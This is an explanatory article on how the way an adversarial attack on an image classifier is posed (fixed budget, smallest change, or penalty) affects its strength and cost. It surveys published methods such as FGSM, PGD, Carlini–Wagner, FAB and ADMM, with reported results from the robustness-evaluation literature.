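# How the formulation of an adversarial attack on an image classifier affects its strength and cost

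## What an adversarial attack is and what its formulation decides

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a search for a small change to an image that makes the classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posed the first such search for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They sought the smallest change that makes the classifier assign a chosen wrong label while keeping the image valid, and later work still starts from this formulation.

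A classifier takes an image as a vector $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1. A grey-scale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels has $hw$ entries, and a colour image has three entries per pixel. The vectors have length 784 for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. From this vector the classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and the label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image so that some other class scores highest at $x+\delta$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier chooses any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it choose one particular class.

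A white-box attack can use the classifier's parameters and therefore its gradients, which measure how fast a score rises or falls as each pixel changes. Small changes chosen without this kind of information do very little. On MNIST in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with root-mean-square perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

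### Measuring the change

Four measures of a perturbation's size are in common use. The $\ell_0$ size is the number of pixels the perturbation alters, the $\ell_1$ size is the sum of the absolute changes, the $\ell_2$ size is the Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single entry. A budget $\epsilon$ caps one of these. For instance, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets every entry change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The allowed set consists of the images that are within the budget and have every entry in $[0,1]$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, so the choice between them is partly convention.

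The choice of norm matters even for a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier gives a four-pixel image the score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, with weights $w = (2, -1, 1, 0)$, and labels it "yes" when the score is positive. If an image scores 1, the attacker needs a perturbation $\delta$ with $w\cdot\delta = -1$ to reach the boundary. If we ignore the pixel limits for now, the smallest such perturbation has size $|f(x)|/\|w\|_q$, a closed form given in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). Here $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation ($\ell_1$ is dual to $\ell_\infty$, and $\ell_2$ to itself). Since $\|w\|_1 = 4$, $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt 6$ and $\|w\|_\infty = 2$, the minimum size is 1/4 in $\ell_\infty$, about 0.41 in $\ell_2$, and 1/2 in $\ell_1$.

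| Norm to minimise | Change to pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 | $\ell_0$ size | $\ell_1$ size | $\ell_2$ size | $\ell_\infty$ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | −1/4, +1/4, −1/4, 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| $\ell_2$ | −1/3, +1/6, −1/6, 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| $\ell_1$ | −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under $\ell_\infty$, moving a second pixel as far as the first does not increase the norm, so every pixel with a nonzero weight moves by the full amount. Under $\ell_2$, each pixel moves in proportion to its weight. Under $\ell_1$, the attacker puts the entire change into the pixel with the largest weight. Under $\ell_0$, the attacker needs to change only one pixel, which can be any of the first three. The attacker never needs to change the fourth pixel because it has no influence on the score.

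With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can lower the score by 1.2 in $\ell_\infty$, and the attack succeeds. The same budget lowers the score by only 0.73 in $\ell_2$ and 0.6 in $\ell_1$, and both attacks fail. All three results are exact, so the difference comes from the perturbations each norm allows rather than from a poor search.

### One linear step: the fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but an attacker can pretend that it is in the neighbourhood of one image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did exactly this. Let $L(x,y)$ be the training loss, which is large when the network gives the true label $y$ a low probability. To first order,

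$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\delta .$$

If no entry may move by more than $\epsilon$, each term of the dot product is largest when its entry moves the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Clipping then sets any entry outside $[0,1]$ to the nearest limit. For the four-pixel classifier with $\epsilon = 1/4$, the formula reproduces the first row of the table.

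Linearity also explains why small changes to each pixel can have a large effect on the classifier's output. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the sign perturbation shifts it by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the $\ell_\infty$ size stays at $\epsilon$. The method is exact for logistic regression. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used it with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deeper network the step is only an approximation, but at the same $\epsilon$ the network still misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits.

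A single step is fast but often imprecise. DeepFool, the 2015 method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, solves the linear problem, moves, linearises again at the new point and repeats until the label changes. Against a small convolutional network on MNIST, its average perturbation was 0.2 of the image's own $\ell_2$ length, compared with 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method, and it took 110 milliseconds instead of 20. Part of the fivefold difference in size comes from how the two were compared. The comparison used $\ell_2$, for which the sign step was not designed, and it gave the sign step one $\epsilon$ for all images, while DeepFool could stop as soon as each image crossed the boundary. Still, repeated small steps became the norm in later attacks.

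### Counting successes and costs

Attack success rate is the share of originally correct images that the attack makes the classifier get wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier still gets right under attack. If a classifier is right on 90% of images and an attack fools it on 60% of those, robust accuracy is 36%. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead computes the success rate over the whole test set and counts an image that was wrong from the start as a success at distance zero. In the same example, that success rate would be 64%, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

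The computation an attack needs is usually measured in queries, each a forward or backward pass through the attacked classifier. The fast gradient sign method needs two queries, while *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) records up to 7,566 for AutoAttack, the fixed sequence of four attacks behind a widely used robustness ranking. Cinà and colleagues point out that counting iterations would be misleading, because some attacks make two queries per iteration, while others restart several times or tune their own settings.

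### What a formulation decides

Behind each of these methods stands an optimisation problem, and writing one down means making four choices.

The objective is the quantity that the attack maximizes or minimizes. It may be the size of the perturbation or a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for whether the label is wrong. The constraints define the set of allowed images. They may cap an $\ell_p$ norm of the perturbation or another measure of change. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019), for example, caps the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of mass times distance moved when pixel mass is shifted to turn one image into the other. The search variable is what the solver adjusts. In the simplest case it is the pixel values, but it can also be a warp of the image or a plan for moving pixel mass.

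Finally, the perturbation budget may apply to each image separately or to many images together. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) follows the usual practice of treating every correctly classified image as a separate problem with its own budget. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes an adversary who perturbs the whole data distribution and has to keep the result within a given Wasserstein distance of the original. That adversary can change some images a lot and leave others untouched.

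Changing the constraints or what the budget is assigned to generally changes the set of images the attacker may use, while changing the objective leaves that set unchanged. A new search variable leaves it unchanged only if the variable can still produce every allowed image.

An equivalent reformulation of a problem has the same best value as the original, and its solutions convert into solutions of the original. A relaxation loosens the constraints or smooths the objective to make the problem easier, but its solution may not solve the original. A restriction limits the search to part of the allowed set.

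The four-pixel example contains all three. Searching for the attacked image $x+\delta$ instead of for $\delta$ is a trivial reformulation. Ignoring the pixel limits was a relaxation. If the first pixel has the value 0.2, it cannot fall by 1/2, so the $\ell_1$ solution in the table does not give a valid image. The best valid attack lowers that pixel to zero, which takes 0.4 off the score, and gets the remaining 0.6 from pixels 2 and 3, for a total $\ell_1$ change of 0.8. The relaxed answer of 0.5 still proves that no valid attack can have a smaller $\ell_1$ change than 0.5. An attacker who wants a small $\ell_2$ change but tries only multiples of the sign vector is solving a restriction, and gets 0.43 when 0.41 was possible. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the fast gradient sign method has the same limitation on real networks, where tuning $\epsilon$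 afterwards may still miss the least perceptible change because it searches along only one line.

The practical difference is what each outcome proves. If no misclassification exists even under constraints looser than the real ones, the image is also safe from the real attacker, but a misclassification found under those constraints may be an artefact of loosening them. Under a restriction, any misclassification found is a real adversarial example, but failing to find one doesn't show that the image is safe. Replacing one norm with another generally fits none of the three categories, because it defines a different problem.

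### Same optimum, different attack

An equivalent reformulation can change the attack that a solver finds, even though by definition the best possible attack stays the same. A gradient method uses only the slope at its current position, and a deep network's loss has many local minima, so the method converges to whichever one its starting point and steps lead to. Reformulating the problem changes the slopes and steps, and therefore where the method stops. This would hardly matter if the problem were convex, because every local minimum would be a global one. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the hard requirement of a wrong label with a penalty, and noted that the replacement would be exact for a convex loss but is an approximation for a neural network.

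The optimisation gap is the distance between what an attack finds and the best possible result for the problem as posed. Measuring it requires the true optimum, which can be found for small networks but not for large ones. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran a strong iterated attack on ten MNIST digits and a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, then used a formal verifier to find the provably smallest perturbation that produced each wrong label. In the 38 of 90 cases where the verifier finished under $\ell_\infty$, the attack's perturbation averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The average reduction was about 12%, but in many individual cases it was 30% or 40%. The attack missed the optimum because gradient descent got stuck in local minima. Starting it a small step towards the true optimum was enough for it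 to get there, but random initial steps did not help much.

With a fixed budget, the same gap means that the attack misses some adversarial examples. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared an exact search with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterated attack. For one MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exact search gave an error of 4.38% and PGD 4.11%. For a network of the same architecture at $\epsilon = 0.4$, the exact search gave 48.98% and PGD 39.22%, so an evaluation using only PGD would have reported a robust accuracy of about 61% instead of the true 51%.

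*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) finds the gap on CIFAR-10 as well. It rewrites the attack problem exactly, with the network's internal switches as explicit constraints, and passes it to a general-purpose nonlinear solver. Both this method and PGD tried to push the logit of the true class as far as possible below that of a wrong class. Over 100 images at $\epsilon = 0.03$, PGD fell short of the true optimum by 0.204 on average, and the new method by 0.003. The improvement can't be credited to the reformulation alone, because the solver and the running time also changed. PGD averaged 0.002 seconds per image, while the new method could take up to about 30 seconds.

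### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the search was poor. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true value. Scionis and colleagues observe that a standard evaluation offers no way to tell a strong defence from a weak attack.

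People have repeatedly mistaken resistance to a weak attack for robustness. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on fast gradient sign examples, and its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later researchers showed that stronger attacks still defeat networks trained this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless. Using attacks adapted to each defence, and staying within the defenders' chosen budgets, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

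They also listed warning signs: success does not rise as the budget grows, it stays below 100% even with an unlimited budget, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. The problem still appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, where some ordinarily trained networks were so confident in their answers that floating-point rounding turned their gradients into zeros. On another of the study's networks, a stronger version of PGD did not become steadily more successful as the budget grew.

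## Fixed budget, smallest change or penalty: three ways to pose the search

An attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong label after only a small change to the image, but these goals conflict. The attacker can limit the size of the change and search within that limit for a wrong label, require a wrong label and search for the smallest change that produces it, or minimize a weighted sum of the change's size and a penalty for not getting a wrong label.

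| Formulation | Problem for one image | Chosen beforehand | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | maximise $L(x+\delta,y)$ subject to $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$ | the budget $\epsilon$ | success or failure at $\epsilon$ |
| Smallest change | minimise $\lVert\delta\rVert$ subject to a wrong label at $x+\delta$ | nothing | a distance |
| Penalty | minimise $\lVert\delta\rVert + c\,f(x+\delta)$ | the weight $c$ | one compromise between size and loss |

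$L$ is a loss that rises as the classifier's prediction moves away from the true label $y$, and $f$ is a loss that falls as the image approaches misclassification. All three problems also require every pixel of $x+\delta$ to be between 0 and 1.

Perfect solvers for the fixed-budget and smallest-change problems would find the same images vulnerable at a budget of $\epsilon$, because a misclassified image exists within $\epsilon$ of the original exactly when the smallest change that causes misclassification is at most $\epsilon$. (This assumes the fixed-budget attack maximises a loss that is higher for every misclassified image than for any correctly classified one, which isn't quite true of the usual training loss.) So if two attacks give different robust accuracies for the same network, images, budget and norm, at least one of them hasn't fully solved its optimisation problem.

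### What a whole curve costs

A smallest-change attack returns one distance per image, and the evaluator can plot the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget from those distances. Suppose four images have smallest changes of 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.09. Robust accuracy is 100% for budgets below 0.02, 75% from there to 0.05, 25% from there to 0.09, and zero from 0.09 on. A fixed-budget attack tests only one $\epsilon$, so the evaluator has to run it again for every point on the curve. A penalty attack also yields a distance, but it has to solve the problem many times to search over $c$.

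Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, timed all three kinds of attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and five budgets. PGD, the standard fixed-budget attack, took 31,900 seconds with 100 restarts. Their own smallest-change attack, FAB, took 12,093 seconds with 100 restarts and 1,209 with ten, and Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack took 3,691. PGD took about 6,400 seconds per budget, roughly half the time of a full FAB run, so at 100 restarts it is faster for a single budget but slower from about the second budget on. Croce and Hein add that PGD could reduce this gap by reusing results, because an image that can be misclassified at a small budget can also be misclassified at every larger one and need not be attacked again.

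### Maximising a loss within a budget

PGD repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and returns to the allowed set after each step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ replaces a point with the nearest point in the allowed set. The $\ell_\infty$ version of the attack uses the sign of the gradient, while the $\ell_2$ version follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

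Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much PGD's starting point affects the local maximum it reaches. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, so they were different maxima, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD.

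Clustered losses do not make restarts useless, though. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that they had trained on PGD examples, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, and counted an image as robust only if every run failed on it. These were the accuracies in 2017:

| Steps per run | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right takes 50 times as many gradients and lowers apparent robustness by 3.9 points. A slightly higher loss can be enough to change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary. At a budget of 8/255, their CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy after a single sign step, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20.

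The weakness of this scheme is its fixed step size, which the attacker has to choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on four networks with seven step sizes. In most runs the loss levelled off early, below the value a better schedule could reach. With very small steps, the loss kept rising for longer but did not end up higher.

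Their replacement, Auto-PGD, leaves only the number of iterations for the user to choose. It starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, enough to cross the whole allowed set, and reviews that step at set checkpoints. With 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early phase of large steps is long and the later phases are short. At a checkpoint the attack halves the step size if either of these holds:

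- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the last checkpoint left the step size alone, and the best loss has not improved since.

After a halving, the search restarts from the best point so far, since short steps only make sense near a good candidate. If the first seven checks all halve the step size, it falls from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/64$. Auto-PGD also has a momentum term that gives the previous move a weight of 0.25. With more iterations, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher, because the search takes large steps for longer.

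In 2020 Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With the standard cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The networks' average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest fixed setting. With two other losses the margin was one to two points. The attacks being compared had the same allowed set, loss and number of iterations, so the whole gain comes from solving the same problem better. The gain is modest compared with the effect of changing the loss, which lowered the averages by more than four points. In most cases where Auto-PGD did worse, the defence had made the gradients uninformative, and PGD with an extreme step of $2\epsilon$ throughout worked best.

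### Adding size and loss together

In their 2013 penalty attack, Szegedy and colleagues minimised $c\,\lVert\delta\rVert$ plus the classifier's loss for the chosen wrong label, and repeated this for different values of $c$. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that can keep variables within limits. Here $c$ multiplies the size of the change instead of the loss, but the possible trade-offs between the two are the same. Against AlexNet, an early network for ImageNet photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

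A weighted sum can miss solutions that both constrained problems would find. Suppose the strongest perturbations of size 0, 1 and 2 raise the loss by 0, 1 and 4. If the attacker charges $\lambda$ per unit of size, the three options score

$$0,\qquad 1-\lambda,\qquad 4-2\lambda .$$

Size 1 beats size 0 only if $\lambda$ is below 1 and beats size 2 only if $\lambda$ is above 3, so no weight makes size 1 the best choice. As $\lambda$ falls past 2, the preferred size jumps from 0 straight to 2. The penalty therefore gives an attacker with a budget of 1 no usable perturbation, although the best choice for that budget has size 1 and a loss of 1. If a loss of 1 is enough to change the label, the smallest successful change the penalty finds has size 2 instead of 1. On a plot of best loss against size, the method finds only points where the curve touches a straight line that never falls below the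 curve. It misses size 1 because the line from size 0 to size 2 has height 2 there, while the actual loss is only 1.

The trouble arises because the penalized score counts things that the constrained problem ignores, and the fix depends on which problem the attacker wants to solve. For a budget of 1, the penalty should apply only to size above 1. With a penalty of 4 per unit of excess, the scores become 0, 1 and 0, so size 1 scores highest. To find the smallest change, the loss should stop increasing once the label is wrong. Capping the losses at 1 gives 0, 1 and 1, and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 then selects size 1.

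Carlini and Wagner used a capped loss of this kind in 2016. Their $\ell_2$ attack minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\,0\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $t$ is the target class. A substitution through the tanh function keeps the pixels valid. The second term is zero as soon as the target class scores highest, so it stops rewarding extra confidence. Carlini and Wagner state that some value of $c$ makes this problem equivalent to the constrained one, and the cap makes the argument short. If the true minimum of the sum has the target label, its penalty is zero. Any other image with that label also has zero penalty, so none of them can be closer to the original.

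With gradient descent, different successful values of $c$ give different distances, although by this argument they should all give the same one. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. A large $c$ makes the first steps follow whichever direction lowers the loss fastest, regardless of distance. All of the extra distance is an optimisation gap, which is the reason for searching over $c$. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best over all tested values, and in 98% it was within 30%.

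The search over $c$ takes a lot of computation. To compare their formulations, Carlini and Wagner used 20 steps of binary search, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each value of $c$. This comes to 200,000 gradient steps, or about 400,000 queries, for one image and one target class. Much of this computation was a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. They report that their $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

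In return, the penalty attack found smaller perturbations than DeepFool, which repeatedly linearises the classifier. In 2016, the average $\ell_2$ size was 1.36 for the penalty attack and 2.11 for DeepFool on MNIST, 0.17 and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 and 0.91 on ImageNet. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty attack, because Carlini and Wagner ran it against many wrong classes (all nine on the two smaller datasets) and kept the easiest, while DeepFool ran once.

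The other norms needed more than a new distance term. A penalty on the $\ell_\infty$ size acts only on the largest entry of the perturbation. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, gradient descent reduces one while the other grows, and oscillates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry above a threshold $\tau$, and multiplied $\tau$ by 0.9 each time all entries were below it. For random targets on MNIST, this gave an average size of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the iterated gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were nearly equal for random targets, and the iterated gradient sign method did better for the easiest target, with 0.0078 compared with 0.0092.

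The $\ell_0$ size has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner ran the $\ell_2$ attack, froze the pixel that contributed least to the result, and repeated until the attack failed. On MNIST with random targets, altering 16 pixels was enough. JSMA, an earlier greedy attack that adds pixels to the altered set instead of removing them, needed at least 45.

### Looking for the smallest change directly

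DeepFool needs neither a budget nor a penalty weight. With several classes, it applies the linear distance formula to the boundary with every other class $l$, which gives an estimated distance of

$$\frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\lVert\nabla z_l - \nabla z_y\rVert_q},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_q$ is again the dual norm. It steps to the nearest boundary and stops at the first misclassified image. This makes it fast, but nothing in the update refers to the original image once the search has left it, so the errors of successive steps accumulate.

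FAB (fast adaptive boundary) fixes this. Suppose an image has two pixels, the perturbation so far is $(0.2, 0)$, and the linearised boundary is the line where the two changes sum to 0.3. DeepFool would move to the nearest point on that line, $(0.25, 0.05)$, which has $\ell_2$ length 0.255. The point on the line nearest the original image is $(0.15, 0.15)$, with length 0.212. Jumping there would be risky, because the linear approximation is reliable only near the current point. FAB instead takes a weighted average of the two points. The weight on the point nearest the original image rises with the current point's distance from the boundary, up to a cap of 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In this example the weight reaches the cap, so the next perturbation is $(0.24, 0.06)$, with length 0.247.

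DeepFool projects onto the estimated boundary and then clips the pixels to the valid range, while FAB finds the nearest point that satisfies both conditions. FAB also overshoots the boundary slightly to make sure it crosses. Whenever it reaches a misclassified image, it records the distance from the original and shrinks the perturbation to 90% of its size, so it follows the boundary while moving back towards the original. A final three-step search along the line between the original and the best result removes the remaining overshoot. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each for PGD.

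In their 2019 experiments, Croce and Hein attacked six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets in each norm. The average robust accuracies, in per cent, were as follows (lower means a stronger attack):

| Norm | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD, 100 restarts | FAB, 10 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 58.8 | – | 46.1 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | 56.1 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 36.4 | 35.6 |
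| $\ell_1$ | – | – | 49.5 | 33.3 | 29.5 |

FAB and PGD perform about equally under $\ell_\infty$. FAB's wide margins in the other two norms are partly due to one MNIST network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, whose gradients are misleading for PGD when the attack uses a different norm. PGD's worst shortfall in $\ell_2$ was 64.8 points. On a version of ImageNet with broader classes, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in $\ell_\infty$ (26.9% against 27.8%) and $\ell_2$ (31.8% against 33.2%), and FAB was stronger in $\ell_1$.

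Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect FAB, because it uses only ratios of logit differences to their gradients. This advantage is unrelated to minimising distance. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, on which PGD with cross-entropy left an apparent robust accuracy of 90.2%. FAB lowered it to 0.3%. When they divided the logits by a million, PGD lowered it to 12.9% with a step of $\epsilon/10$ and 2.5% with a step of $\epsilon/2$.

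DDN (decoupled direction and norm, 2018) also searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ change, but without a penalty weight. Each iteration takes a PGD-like step along the gradient, which determines only the perturbation's direction, and then rescales the perturbation to a prescribed length. That length shrinks by a fixed percentage if the image is currently misclassified and grows by the same percentage otherwise, so the perturbed image soon hovers around the decision boundary.

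FMN (fast minimum-norm, 2021) extends this idea to all four norms. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the radius using DeepFool's linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. From then on, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far after each success and expands it after each failure. These adjustments get smaller over the run, so the radius settles.

DDN and FMN are in effect fixed-budget attacks that adjust the budget, or radius, as they run, and other fixed-budget attacks can be converted in the same way. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues did this to Auto-PGD, producing APGD$_\text{min}$. For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, the gradient step and the checkpoints are unchanged, but the step size scales with the radius. When the step size is halved, the search returns to the best adversarial example instead of the point of highest loss. One run gives a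 distance for each image, and these distances give the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

### Splitting the problem in two

The smallest-change problem combines a simple but often awkward function, the norm, with a complicated but mostly smooth one, the network. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, separates them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, keep two copies of the attacked image. Copy $a$ should be close to the original $x$, and copy $b$ should have the target label. A third variable $s$ accumulates the disagreement between them. Each round has three updates:

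$$a \leftarrow \arg\min_a\; D(a-x) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert a-b+s\rVert_2^2,$$

$$b \leftarrow \arg\min_b\; g(b) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert a-b+s\rVert_2^2,$$

$$s \leftarrow s + a - b .$$

$D$ measures the size of the change, $g$ is $c$ times the capped logit loss of Carlini and Wagner, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the copies are pulled together. If the copies continue to differ, $s$ grows and pushes them closer.

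The advantage is that updating $a$ doesn't require the network and, except in $\ell_\infty$, has an exact solution. For the squared $\ell_2$ size, $a$ is a weighted average of $b-s$ and the original, and the original has a weight of 1/11 at Zhao and colleagues' setting of $\rho=20$. For $\ell_1$, every entry of the proposed change moves towards zero by $1/\rho$, stopping at zero if it reaches it. For $\ell_0$, every entry whose square is below $2/\rho$ becomes zero and the others stay the same. At the starting value of $\rho=3$ on MNIST, this keeps only changes larger than about 0.82 of the full brightness range. The method can therefore measure the size of a change by the number of pixels changed, which a plain gradient method cannot do.

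In 2018, Zhao and colleagues compared the average perturbation sizes of attacks with randomly chosen target classes. Every attack listed had a 100% success rate. Each cell shows the baseline first and ADMM second.

| Norm | Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | Carlini–Wagner | 17.5 → 15.7 | 19.6 → 18.8 | – |
| $\ell_1$ | elastic-net attack | 12.5 → 10.6 | 6.4 → 5.0 | 165.5 → 92.7 |
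| $\ell_2$ | Carlini–Wagner | 2.00 → 1.87 | 0.347 → 0.337 | 0.681 → 0.568 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | iterated gradient sign | 0.233 → 0.178 | 0.015 → 0.011 | 0.013 → 0.006 |

The $\ell_2$ row gives the cleanest comparison, because both attacks pursue the same smallest-change problem with the same capped loss. ADMM's changes are about 3% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 17% smaller on ImageNet. In the $\ell_1$ row, part of ADMM's gain comes from minimising $\ell_1$ itself, since the elastic-net attack minimises a mixture of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. The computation in the $\ell_\infty$ row is very unequal, with ten gradient steps for each budget the baseline tried and 100 rounds of 2,000 network steps for ADMM. Even in $\ell_2$, ADMM still searches over $c$, taking ten rounds with nine values of $c$ each and 1,000 Adam steps per value, or 90,000 steps in total. In the hardest ImageNet test, where each attack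 had to reach the most difficult target, ADMM succeeded on 97% of images and Carlini–Wagner on all of them, so their averages cover different sets of images.

Augmented Lagrangian attacks remove the outer search by working with a single copy of the image and adjusting the weight on misclassification, called the multiplier, during the run. The multiplier rises while the image is still classified correctly, so the search concentrates on changing the label, and falls once the image is misclassified, so the search concentrates on reducing the norm. An additional penalty that grows faster than linearly with the violation of the misclassification constraint stabilizes the process. ALMA (2021) is the main attack of this type for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. Primal-dual attacks such as PDGD, for $\ell_2$, and PDPGD, for all four norms, also adjust the weight during the run, with descent steps on the perturbation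 and ascent steps on the weight.

Scionis and colleagues run every smallest-change solver in their 2026 comparison for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, which is 1/400 of the number Carlini and Wagner used for a single image and target in 2016.

### A smooth count of pixels

A count of altered pixels jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient carries no information. Sigma-zero (2024) replaces it with

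$$\lVert\delta\rVert_0 \approx \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},$$

with a small constant $\sigma$. For $\sigma=0.001$, an entry of 0.5 counts as 0.996, an entry of 0.01 as 0.09, and an untouched entry as 0. The gradient is close to zero for large entries and considerable for small ones, so descent leaves the important pixels alone and draws the marginal ones back. The formula is a relaxation: each term stays below 1, so the smooth count is always lower than the true count when any pixel has changed.

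Descent on the smooth count leaves many entries tiny but nonzero, and these would still count as altered pixels. After each step, the attack sets every entry below a threshold to exactly zero. The threshold rises while the image is misclassified and falls while it is not, much like the radius in DDN. The final count is exact because it is taken from the thresholded perturbation, so the relaxation affects only the path of the search. ADMM's $\ell_0$ update also zeroes small entries, but its threshold depends on $\rho$, whose value Zhao and colleagues had to search for with repeated runs.

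Scionis and colleagues offer the most recent comparison of these solvers. They built ensembles of smallest-change attacks with a greedy rule, which repeatedly gives queries to whichever attack improves the estimated curve most per query. Of 12,000 queries per image, including restarts and runs aimed at particular classes, the shares were:

| Norm | Queries per solver |
|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | sigma-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
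| $\ell_1$ | APGD$_\text{min}$ 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| $\ell_2$ | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGD$_\text{min}$ 2,900 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | APGD$_\text{min}$ 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

DDN was available for $\ell_2$ but received no queries. This doesn't show that it is weak, because the rule counts only what a solver adds to those already in the ensemble. No solver leads in all four norms. Converted Auto-PGD gets most of the queries in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, while in $\ell_2$ most go to methods that adjust a multiplier. The smallest-change formulation also loses little strength at a single perturbation budget. On 13 networks not used in the selection, the 12,000-query ensembles were at least as strong as the mostly fixed-budget AutoAttack on every network in $\ell_2$, and trailed it by an average of 0.2 points in $\ell_\infty$.

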